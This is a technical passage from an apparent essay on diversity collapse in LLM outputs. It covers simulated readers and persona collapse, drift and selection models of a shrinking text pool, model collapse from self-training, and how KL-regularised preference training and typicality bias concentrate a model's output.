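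Even if a classifier can recover the audience profile from a text, the text may not fit that audience well. If a model put the word "ward" in every slogan for nurses, the classifier would identify the audience accurately whether or not any nurse liked the slogans. Embedding-based audience fit has a similar weakness, since a model can raise the score by copying phrases from the biography.

### Asking a simulated reader

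The company could instead ask simulated readers what they prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a model prompted with a reader's biography comments on each of two messages, then chooses one. *TextBO* uses ratings from 1 to 5. According to *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025), *TextBO* computes an expected rating for each of 200 personas from the probabilities that the judge model assigns to the five numbers, then averages the results. *LLM Personas* also estimates that distinguishing an improved prompt from the original would take between 46 and 1,180 personas, depending on the scenario.

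A higher rating may only mean that a message has improved for everyone. *FocusGen* (2026) acknowledges this problem in a test with 27 people, in which a model refined images to match each person's tastes. The researchers did not show people images refined for somebody else, so they could not separate personal fit from general improvement. When the *TextBO* researchers repeated their experiment with a judge that had no profile, scores were higher and improved faster. Much of the improvement may therefore require no knowledge of the audience.

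The company can again solve this by subtracting how often a slogan wins among the other readers from how often it wins among its intended readers.

Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, separated general from specific appeal using real people's reactions. One of their datasets records whether 63,795 people took the action that advocacy emails asked for. Instead of starting from a description, their model learns one number for each person. The probability that message j persuades person i is

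p = σ(αᵢφⱼ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here αᵢ is the person's position on a scale, φⱼ is how strongly the message divides people along that scale, and βⱼ is how hard the message is for anyone to accept. Suppose half the readers are at α = 1 and half at α = −1. A message with φ = 0 and β = −1 persuades 73% of each half. A second message with φ = 2 and β = 0 persuades 88% of one half and 12% of the other, or 50% overall. Selecting on the average response would keep the first message, although half the readers respond better to the second.

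### Persona collapse

Simulated readers are useful for selection only if they differ from one another roughly as real readers do. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using 1,144 personas built from 26 attributes. It had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona and compared the answers with those of 2,058 Americans.

Three measures compare the simulated people's answers with those of human participants. Coverage is the share of participants who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close the participant's human neighbours are. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Uniformity describes whether the answers spread out or form clumps, and seven of the eight models clumped more than people did. Complexity estimates how many independent ways the answers vary around each point. It was 14.4 for people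 and between 4.6 and 7.3 for those seven models. The eighth model, MiniMax-M2-Her, scored 22.3 on complexity but had the lowest coverage, so its answers were varied but mostly unlike any participant's.

CoSER-Llama-8B was the most extreme case, giving the middle answer 83.7% of the time. Its effective number of answer options was 1.36, compared with 3.69 for people. But the same model used the widest range of answers on a set of moral questions, so results on one task are a poor guide to results on another.

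The personas did not match the American participants, which could explain part of the gap but not all of it, because Qwen3-32B's answers still formed separate clusters when it used the participants' own profiles. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped. The models that followed their assigned traits most closely also exaggerated them, with gaps of more than six standard deviations between "high" and "low" personas. Personality researchers consider a gap of two standard deviations huge, although they don't usually compare people who have been told to be extreme. The study included no general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the problem may be smaller in the strongest systems.

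More detailed profiles don't seem to solve the problem. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, started with age and gender and gradually added attributes such as education and background. They averaged each model's internal activations while it answered as each persona. The mean distance between personas fell by 54% to 59% in three instruction-trained models, and by roughly 23% to 35% in versions without that training. Straight-line distances like these also depend on the length of the vectors, so these drops don't mean that behaviour became 54% to 59% less varied.

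There is also some evidence about behaviour. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly and checked whether the simulated groups disagreed to a similar degree. Correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. Using only strongly opposed pairs makes a high correlation harder to get, but the negative values are still a bad sign. In a separate test, personas with only age and gender predicted whether companies' social media posts would get high or low engagement with 61.8% accuracy. Detailed, expert-defined customer profiles reached 50.7%, about chance level.

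### How a narrow audience distorts selection

Suppose 100 customers each vote for one of the company's 150 slogans, and ten of them vote for the only one that mentions privacy. Those ten votes guarantee it a place in the top 20, because at most nine other slogans can also get ten. If the company instead uses 100 simulated customers who all react like a typical customer, the privacy slogan gets no votes and drops out. More simulated customers of the same kind would make the ranking more stable but no more accurate.

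The same bias operates in every round, so the pool moves towards whatever the simulated readers have in common. Exaggerated personas could cause a different distortion by rewarding slogans that caricature nurses or students.

Simulated readers may also respond more to which model wrote a text than to the persona it was given. In Roytburg and Ippolito's social network, which used four models, the writer's model explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, while the persona explained 5.6%. Most of the model's effect came from the content and style of its posts. Selection by such readers could therefore favour one model's style across every audience.

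### Similarity between persuader and reader

The apparent author of a message can also resemble its audience. In a master's thesis, Roy tested whether simulated people persuade each other more when they have more in common. Nine models with up to 14 billion parameters played 18 people, in groups whose members shared 0%, 50% or 90% of their attributes. One model wrote an argument for or against a propaganda statement, and another answered five questions about the statement before and after reading it.

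Beliefs changed on average about 1.6% more in the 90% group than in the 0% group. This is a relative difference, so it does not mean that another 1.6% of readers were persuaded. The measure records only the size of a change, so a reader who moved away from the argument counts as much as one who moved towards it. The groups contained different people, and that alone could produce such a small gap. An analysis in the thesis's appendix shows no reliable overall trend.

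The choice of model for the simulated reader mattered far more. The average change was about 0.04 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and about 0.25 with Phi-3-mini. The result is therefore very weak evidence that similarity helps, even among simulated readers, and it doesn't show whether tailored text persuades people.

### Tracking fit and variety together

No known study tracks both the diversity of texts and their audience fit over repeated rounds of selection. *TextBO* comes closest. It uses detailed profiles to improve advertisements over several rounds, but its average rating measures neither diversity nor fit. It is therefore unknown how often selection produces the pattern in the invented example, where similarity to each profile rises even though fit is completely lost.

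The slogan company could check its own slogans by recording audience fit, homogeneity across all the slogans, and homogeneity within each audience's set in every round. If audience fit fell while overall homogeneity rose, the slogans for different audiences would be becoming more alike. If audience fit held steady while homogeneity rose only within the sets, each audience would be getting more copies of its own favourite idea.

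## How repeated selection narrows a pool of texts

A pool of texts can lose variety by chance or because a judge keeps preferring the same kind of text. Simple formulas for these two processes give different predictions about how fast variety is lost and which texts survive, which helps in working out why a real pool has narrowed.

### Drift

Suppose each new pool is a random sample of M texts from the old one, with repeats allowed. If a phrasing has a share p of the old pool, then

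probability that it is absent from the new pool = (1 − p)^M

In a pool of 150 slogans, a phrasing with a 1% share has about a 22% chance of disappearing in the next round, while one with a 10% share has about a one in seven million chance. Rare phrasings therefore gradually disappear while common ones appear safe.

Drift leaves a phrasing's expected share in the next round at exactly p, even if the phrasing is rare. Each round adds a variance of p(1 − p)/M around that average. For the 1% phrasing, this means a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the share itself. These random steps accumulate until the share reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. If many companies ran the same random selection, the phrasing would keep an average share of 1%, because it would take over about one pool in 100 and vanish from the rest. For this reason, *A Probabilistic Perspective on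 Model Collapse* (2025) defines collapse by what happens in a single run. Developers usually carry out one sequence of training, so an average over many sequences is of little use to them.

In a large pool, drift takes a long time to make one phrasing replace all others. If two phrasings start out equally common in a pool of M texts, one takes over after about 1.39 × M rounds on average, or 208 rounds for 150 slogans. Schaeffer and colleagues use a similar estimate to argue against fears of total model collapse. They argue that with roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of such a collapse. However, rare forms disappear long before one phrasing takes over.

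In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) measured the loss of words and phrases when a program repeatedly regenerated the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. The program counted which words followed each pair of words, generated a new text of the same size from those counts, then repeated the process on the new text. After 12 rounds, between 41% and 47% of each author's vocabulary remained, but only 17% to 21% of the three-word sequences. Phrases disappear faster than words because every word in a phrase has to survive and recur in the right order. When the program kept half of the text in each round, 84% of Doyle's vocabulary and 68% of the sequences survived.

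In another test, Riis added rare spelling variants to Austen's text, and these declined too, because drift removes rare features whether or not they are worth keeping.

### Selection as a series of contests

Now suppose a judge chooses which texts to copy. Two texts are drawn at random from a large pool, and a copy of the one the judge prefers goes into the next pool. Both texts are then put back, and the process repeats until the next pool is full. Every text uses either phrasing A or phrasing B, the share of texts using A is p, and the judge prefers a text with A to a text with B with probability a.

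Both texts are A with probability p², in which case A is certain to win. The pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p), and A then wins with probability a. The new share of A is therefore

p′ = p² + 2a × p(1 − p) = p + (2a − 1) × p(1 − p)

If a is 0.5, the share stays the same. Otherwise, the change depends on the strength of the preference, 2a − 1, and on p(1 − p), which is largest when the pool is evenly split. Once nearly all the texts are A, most contests are between two copies of A, so the share changes more slowly.

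Even a weak preference lets A take over the pool. With a = 0.55, A wins 11 contests out of 20, which a casual observer would probably take for a tie, but A still grows from 50% to 99% of the pool in 45 rounds. With a = 0.6, this takes 22 rounds.

The table also shows a pool of twenty equally common ideas. One idea beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the others tie among themselves.

| Round | Share of A (two phrasings) | Effective number | Share of the favourite (twenty ideas) | Effective number |
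|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 5% | 20.0 |
| 10 | 73% | 1.79 | 12% | 19.2 |
| 20 | 89% | 1.43 | 27% | 15.5 |
| 30 | 96% | 1.20 | 49% | 8.9 |
| 45 | 99% | 1.05 | 82% | 2.8 |
| 75 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 99% | 1.1 |

With twenty ideas, the effective number barely changes in the first ten rounds, even though the favourite's share more than doubles. A company that last checked its pool at round 10 would miss almost the entire collapse.

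This contest is a special case of the process that Ferbach and colleagues studied, in which the judge picks one of K candidates with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Showing the judge more candidates narrows the pool faster, but only up to a limit. As K grows, the factor by which each round multiplies the odds of A against B approaches a/(1 − a). At that limit, with a = 0.55, A would reach 99% in 23 rounds, about twice as fast as with pairs. A judge who always picked the candidate with the highest score would narrow the pool much faster.

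Ferbach and colleagues also proved that each round improves the average score (measured on that exponential scale) by an amount at least proportional to the variance of the scores still in the pool. Selection therefore removes the differences that make further improvement possible. Texts that tie for the highest score survive in their original proportions, so twenty equally good slogans could in theory remain indefinitely, though in a finite pool drift would still reduce their number.

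Adding fresh material changes the end point. Suppose 10% of every new pool consists of new drafts, half of them A. With a = 0.55, A's share then settles at about 69%. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that mixing in real data at every step limits how far the pool can move from where it began.

The formula also assumes that the judge's preference stays the same however common A becomes. If A wins 60% of contests when it is rare but only 40% when it is common, the pool settles at an even split. A judge who sees only two slogans at a time can't adjust its preference to how common A is.

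### Telling drift from selection

The speed of selection depends on the strength of the preference and barely on the size of the pool, while drift slows as the pool grows. In a pool of 150 slogans split evenly between A and B, drift alone takes an average of 208 rounds to leave only A or only B, while a 55% preference for A brings it to 99% of the pool in about 45. With 15,000 slogans, drift takes about 21,000 rounds and selection still takes about 45. With 20 slogans, drift takes only about 28 rounds, so it can easily override such a weak preference.

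If the slogan company restarted its loop ten times from the same evenly split pool, drift alone would also make A win about half the time, while selection would usually produce the same winner. When both act together, a standard approximation from population genetics predicts that, with a = 0.55 and an even start, A almost always wins in a pool of 150, but B still wins about 12% of the time in a pool of 20. The model's own biases could also produce the same winner every time, so the company would still need the run with randomly chosen winners.

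Chance matters most when a good idea is new. A single slogan among 150 that wins 55% of its contests has about an 82% chance of vanishing, compared with 99.3% if the judge had no preference. The judge's preference greatly improves its odds of surviving, but most slightly better ideas are lost before they become common enough for that preference to outweigh chance.

### Publishing what is typical or publishing to a standard

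In the contest model, each phrasing is copied whole. Riis instead models a public body of text that programs learn from and then add to. People and institutions decide what lasts in it, and *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that their choices can have consequences even if no one retrains a model.

The writers in Riis's theory are n-gram models, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous n − 1 words in the existing text. A trigram model, for example, uses the previous two words. Some writers also look L words ahead before choosing a word, so they effectively work with blocks of r = n + L words.

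A model with a short memory misses longer patterns. In the endless sequence 001001001..., a 0 is followed by another 0 half the time and by a 1 the other half, while a 1 is always followed by a 0. A model that looks back one symbol learns these frequencies correctly, but it will also write 000 and 101, which never occur in the original. Riis measures the missing structure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the number of extra bits needed to encode the original using the short-memory model's probabilities. In this example, it is two-thirds of a bit for each block of three symbols. When the divergence is zero, Riis calls the text "shallow", meaning that a longer memory would give no advantage.

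Riis calls publication descriptive when writers publish whatever is typical of the existing text and apply no standard of quality. Riis proves that the body of text can then be stable only if it is shallow. Suppose writers recycle 80% of the text in each round and short-memory models write the other 20%. The models reproduce the short patterns but scramble the longer ones, so 80% of the longer structure remains after one round and about 11% after ten. Eventually the longer patterns are gone, so looking ahead is no longer useful.

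Under normative publication, writers favour text that meets a standard of quality, correctness or novelty. If meeting the standard requires structure that a short-memory model can't produce, the stable text keeps some of that structure. The divergence can be as high as L × log₂ s bits, where s is the number of different symbols. This theorem covers "soft" rules, which make better texts more likely to appear but don't exclude the others. It therefore doesn't directly cover a company that keeps only the top 20 of 150 slogans.

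Riis compared the descriptive and normative regimes in a matched run with five symbols, trigram models and blocks of five symbols. In both, writers working with whole blocks supplied 80% of each generation and trigram models supplied the rest. The descriptive writers reused the current blocks, while the normative writers published from a fixed target of 30 randomly chosen blocks. After 40 generations, the divergence was below 0.00001 bits in the descriptive version and 2.57 bits in the normative one, out of a possible 4.64.

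The 2.57 bits are less impressive than they look because 80% of every generation came from a fixed target, so some long structure was almost certain to persist. Riis also describes both versions as starting with text generated from a trigram model, which has little or no structure longer than a trigram to lose. The run therefore shows that a standard can introduce and maintain structure, but the claim that typical publishing destroys structure depends mainly on the theorem.

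Text can also have long structure without variety, as it would if it repeated one long poem forever. A demanding standard can cause diversity collapse if only a few texts satisfy it. In Riis's experiment with Doyle's fiction, one filter favoured words from which the model could continue for several more steps without falling back on a shorter memory. The filter kept the longer memory in use, but the text became more repetitive.

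Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models. A third theorem carries over best. Under it, a model trained to predict the next token moves towards the distribution of the published text, as far as its design allows, so whatever earlier writers and editors filtered out will be rarer in what it learns. The results about short memory carry over less well, because current models can take in an entire story at once and have no difficulty with a six-word slogan. They can also write a phrase missing from the latest batch of training text, either because they learned it earlier or because they can assemble it from other patterns, so a loss need not be permanent.

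### Models trained on their own output

The first experiments with neural models reused generated text without filtering it. Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small model this way, each on the previous one's output, and the text became increasingly incoherent. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models' perplexity on real text, a measure of how poorly they predict it, started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when the researchers kept none of the original data. Penalising repeated phrases made the later models worse.

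Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small models on simple children's stories, used each model to generate new stories, and either replaced the previous data with them or added them to it. Prediction error rose with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Error still rose, though more slowly, when they used only synthetic stories in a set as large as the accumulated one, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the benefit of accumulation.

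The drift formula helps explain this. If every round adds a batch of the same size, the nth batch is 1/n of the total and adds 1/n² as much variance as it would if it replaced everything. All the later rounds together add less variance than a single round of full replacement. The original texts also remain available, so no phrasing disappears completely.

Keeping old texts also weakens the effect of selection. If the company kept every slogan from every round and drew its contests from the whole collection, a 55% preference for A would take more than a billion billion rounds to raise A's share from 50% to 99%. But the company discards the losers, so it doesn't get this protection.

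Accumulating real and synthetic data prevents the steady growth in error that many people call model collapse, but it doesn't necessarily preserve variety. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data for a model that generates faces, its output still became less varied and seemed to lose details such as glasses. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, nobody had established how accumulation affects the kinds of collapse that don't concern average error. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studied networks of models that learn from one another and found that even a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its sources are stable.

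Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, directly measured the variety of text produced by a 350-million-parameter model over six rounds of training. The first round used text written by people, and each later round used only the previous model's output. The tasks were summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. The variety of words, sentence structures and meanings fell, especially in the more creative tasks.

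Variety falls unevenly across a language. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) followed five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through eleven generations, counting the original model as the first. In each generation, the model wrote 3,000 short texts and then trained on them. In GPT-2, the smallest model, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" became 126% more frequent and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more frequent. Question marks fell by 92%, passive verbs by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

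By common measures of complexity, however, GPT-2's writing appeared to get richer. Its sentences became longer chains of clauses and phrases, which raised the average depth of their grammatical trees by 45%, and the proportion of different words in a passage rose by 10%.

Liu ranked 17 features by how many nested grammatical relations each one requires. Across the five models, this ranking had a correlation of 0.54 with how fast features declined, while a feature's initial frequency had a correlation of only 0.23. Training on human text produced no such pattern. Chance loss of rare forms therefore can't fully explain the decline. Many features also moved in the same direction in all five models, whereas drift should move them in different directions in different models. This suggests that training on a model's own output systematically favors some features over others.

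The pattern is a tendency with large exceptions. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation was 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with only 17 features. In one of the larger models, question marks became 44% more common and parentheses 723% more common, apparently because the model had started writing in the style of an internet forum. Some of the rankings are also debatable. For example, Liu counts irregular past-tense verbs as structurally deeper than regular ones, although "went" and "walked" have the same grammatical function.

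### Filtering between generations

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested the effect of selection on two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages, and the next trained on all of them, on a random 70%, or on the 70% that scored highest in an independent evaluation. A larger model scored each passage by checking whether it could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

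Without a filter, rare constructions disappeared first. Over the ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. This fits drift better than Liu's results do, but the two experiments tracked different features and used different training methods. Guo, Wu and Yiu started from the same base model in each generation, while Liu kept training the previous generation's model.

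The main measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, which matters for combining familiar parts into new sentences. Without a filter, this score began at 0.41 in the first model, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It ended at 0.33 with the random filter, which was statistically indistinguishable from no filter, and at 0.48 with the quality filter. Irregular verb forms, one kind of variety, declined by 43% without a filter and by 15% with the quality filter.

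The random and quality filters kept the same number of passages, so the difference must come from what the evaluation rewarded. It rewarded passages that conveyed their content, which helped preserve structures that convey content. But the filter discarded only 30% of the passages, whereas a company that keeps 20 slogans out of 150 discards 87%. If the company's judges reward familiar ideas expressed smoothly, an unusual slogan has little chance of surviving many rounds.

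## Training on preferences

Besides filtering a model's output, developers can train the model on judges' preferences. They usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference model, the version from before this training. At common settings, that penalty is too weak to stop a mild preference from dominating the model's output.

### The objective and its solution

Judges first choose between pairs of texts. The developer then fits a reward r(y), a score for each text y, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often judges prefer one text to the other:

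probability that judges prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If a share p of the judges prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). The developer then looks for the distribution over texts, π, that maximises

average reward of texts from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model's distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over texts the trained model writes. KL is zero if training has not changed the distribution, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Some developers skip the separate reward and train directly on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same ideal solution.

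To find that solution, consider moving a little probability from text B to text A. The move gains r(A) − r(B) in reward. It costs β times the difference between ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)). At the optimum the gain equals the cost for every pair of texts, which gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose the developer uses the trained model as the new reference model and trains again with the same reward. This multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/β) once more, so after T rounds

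π_T(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(T × r(y)/β) / Z_T

A single round with β divided by T would have the same result as T rounds at β. The penalty in each round only limits how far the model moves from the previous round's result, so the model can keep moving away from the original. Repeated selection works in much the same way. In the process that Ferbach and colleagues studied, when a judge picks from a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies each text's share by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)). One round of preference training at β = 0.1 therefore ideally has the same effect as ten rounds of that selection.

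The formula for T rounds assumes that the reward stays the same. If the slogan company collected new votes each round, its judges might tire of the winning phrase and start to prefer something else. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) suggests, as a plausible explanation for one of its results, that refreshing both the reference model and the preference data can expose a model to rarer solutions.

### How a 60% preference becomes 98% of the output

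*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives what the solution implies when judges disagree. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, and a share p of the judges prefer A, the trained model's odds of writing A are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power 1/β. With 60% of the judges preferring A and β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes A about 98% of the time.

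According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows the share of A in the ideal solution.

| Judges who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The output matches the judges' opinions only at β = 1. The penalty has so little effect at lower values because giving up B adds little to it. Never writing B again would add a penalty of β × ln 2, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1, while raising the average reward by half of ln 1.5, or about 0.20.

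The same thing happens with more than two answers. Suppose the reference model writes twenty ideas equally often, and judges prefer one of them to each of the others 60% of the time but have no preference among the other nineteen. One round of training at β = 0.1 raises the preferred idea's share of the output from 5% to 75% and cuts the effective number of ideas from 20 to 3.6. A second round raises its share to 99%.

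The result also depends on how often the reference model writes A. The same training raises A to 87% if the reference model writes it 10% of the time, but to only 37% if it writes it 1% of the time. A good but unusual slogan may therefore need several rounds of training or a much stronger preference to become common.

These figures describe the ideal solution, and real training may stop well short of it. Slocum and colleagues still saw the tendency when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

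Amplifying a majority is sometimes useful. If 60% of judges recognise the better answer and the rest make mistakes, a model that gives the better answer 98% of the time is an improvement. Slocum and colleagues used preference data in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But a 60/40 vote looks the same whether the minority is mistaken or has different taste, so training treats both cases alike.

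### Typicality bias

If A were the more unusual slogan in the 60/40 example, training would make the model more original. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that judges usually prefer familiar text, a tendency they call "typicality bias". They connect it to psychological research, which finds that people tend to like what they have seen before and to think better of text that is easy to process.

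They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × ln π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is how good the text really is and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's own probability serves as the measure of how typical a text is. Putting this reward into the ideal solution gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

If several texts are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their original probabilities to a power greater than 1. Suppose the reference model divides its slogans 60%, 30% and 10% among three equally good ideas. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. Even a small bias can therefore decide the outcome when texts are equally good, as jokes, stories and slogans often are.

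To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness, but raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one that was more probable under a pretrained model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another.

The estimate of 0.57 can't go directly into the formula with β = 0.1, because it uses average probabilities per token and HelpSteer's own rating scale. Two equally correct answers may also differ in quality, and the more probable one may be clearer. The test is therefore good evidence that raters prefer probable text, but weaker evidence that this preference is a bias rather than sound judgment. Either way, raters favour what the model already tends to write. The paper is best known for a workaround, which is to ask a model for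 several answers along with their probabilities.

### Is collapse built into the objective?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2026) argues that diversity collapse is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set, although people often blame it on faulty training, such as too little exploration. Small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability. When β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.001, the optimal distribution effectively contains one answer, and a better training algorithm would only reach that distribution more reliably.

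They also point out that when two answers have equal rewards, the ideal solution keeps the reference model's ratio between them at every value of β. All correct answers have equal rewards when a program marks each answer right or wrong, so if the reference model writes one correct answer nine times as often as another, the ideal solution does too. Training fails to correct this imbalance but does not create it, so it is weaker evidence of collapse than the exponential effect.

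A natural response is to reverse the divergence and use KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes very large if the trained model nearly abandons anything that the reference model writes. GX-Chen and colleagues find that this version also tends to favour concentrated distributions at common settings. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a bound for it:

probability of everything except the best answer ≤ β × (1 − the best answer's original probability) / Δ

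where Δ is the gap in reward between the best answer and its closest rival. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, the bound is 12%, and solving the equations exactly leaves B with about 11%. That is far better than the 2% under the usual penalty, and B's share shrinks only in proportion to β instead of exponentially. Reversing the divergence therefore slows the collapse considerably, but doesn't prevent it when β is small.

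Training may also lose variety on the way to the optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple model that learns by small steps towards higher average reward, with no penalty. They proved that

rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i and aᵢ is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose two equally good answers with a reward of 1 have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the remaining 40% of answers earn nothing. The average reward is 0.6, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.4. But the two terms are 0.16 and 0.08, so the more common answer pulls ahead even though it is no better. The effect weakens as the bad answers disappear, because the good ones are then barely above average. In an experiment on a grid with several equally rewarding regions,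 a widely used training algorithm still put most of its probability on one of them.

### Proofs that every output remains possible

Other papers draw what sounds like the opposite conclusion from the same ideal solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the solution, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. The proof is correct, since exp(r(y)/β) is never zero, but it rules out only the complete loss of an output. It doesn't rule out mode collapse in the usual sense, because an output can remain possible without ever appearing. In the 60/40 example, B keeps about 2% of the probability at β = 0.1, and the effective number of answers is 1.09. At β = 0.01, the model would write B about once in 400 million billion attempts.

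The case for the penalty is stronger when answers are simply right or wrong. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β approaches zero, the ideal solution approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. The right answers keep their original proportions, so in theory this training need not reduce variety among them.

Dymetman then explains why real training may not achieve this. A model may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and the easiest way for it to be right nearly every time is to memorise a few right answers. In a small example, a model wrote sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was valid if it began and ended with the same symbol, as nine of the 27 do. The model chose each symbol using only the previous one, so it had no access to the first symbol when it wrote the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its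 probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although under the ideal distribution the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 would have had about 49% between them.

The same limited model could have come much closer to the ideal distribution if it had been trained towards that distribution directly. Current language models have far longer memories, so these percentages don't apply to them. But Dymetman also found that a model with enough memory to represent the ideal solution still collapsed when β was small, because rapid early gains in accuracy led it towards a narrow set of answers.

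The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The penalty keeps every output possible, and with right-or-wrong rewards it could in principle preserve much more diversity. For matters of taste, where rewards differ slightly from one text to the next, even the ideal solution has little diversity unless β is large.

### Where training removes variety

Studies of open models whose developers publish a copy after each training stage find that much of the loss happens before the preference stage, although the formulas might suggest that most of it happens there. Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning between 16 answers to the same prompt, across 15 tasks. The table shows how much each stage changed this distance in three lines of Olmo 3, as a percentage of its value in the pretrained model. The Think line learns to reason before answering, while the Instruct line answers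 directly.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers, all from two other models. Preference training then had little variety left to remove. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored part of the lost variety. DPO then removed 37% of the variety the model had at that point. The same method can therefore appear to reduce variety very little or quite a lot, depending on the data used in earlier training.

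RL-Zero skipped fine-tuning and DPO. Its stories kept almost all the pretrained model's variety but were no better than that model's stories. Its high score is weak evidence that training on taste preserves variety, because its rewards were mostly for checkable tasks such as mathematics and code. The reinforcement learning in the other two lines also used checkable rewards, with no KL penalty, so DPO is the only stage in the table that tests the preference formula.

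Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a set of basic programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Turning off the Think models' reasoning made many answers worse and increased variety only slightly, on a few tasks. The narrowing was therefore in the trained model itself, not in the reasoning it produced before answering.

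Imitation may also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. The Instruct line's examples came partly from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences. A model that copies their answers could inherit their narrow range of responses before its own developer collects any preference data. The Olmo comparison can't show how much of the loss arose this way.

### Habits from pretraining

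Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the similarity back further, to the pretrained models. For four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, they collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests after each training stage that followed pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only a little.

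A cosine of 0.7 is weak evidence on its own, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas often score that high. The ranking of requests is more informative. Requests that produced the most uniform answers after one stage nearly always did so after the next (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99). The later stages seem to strengthen existing patterns more than create new ones.

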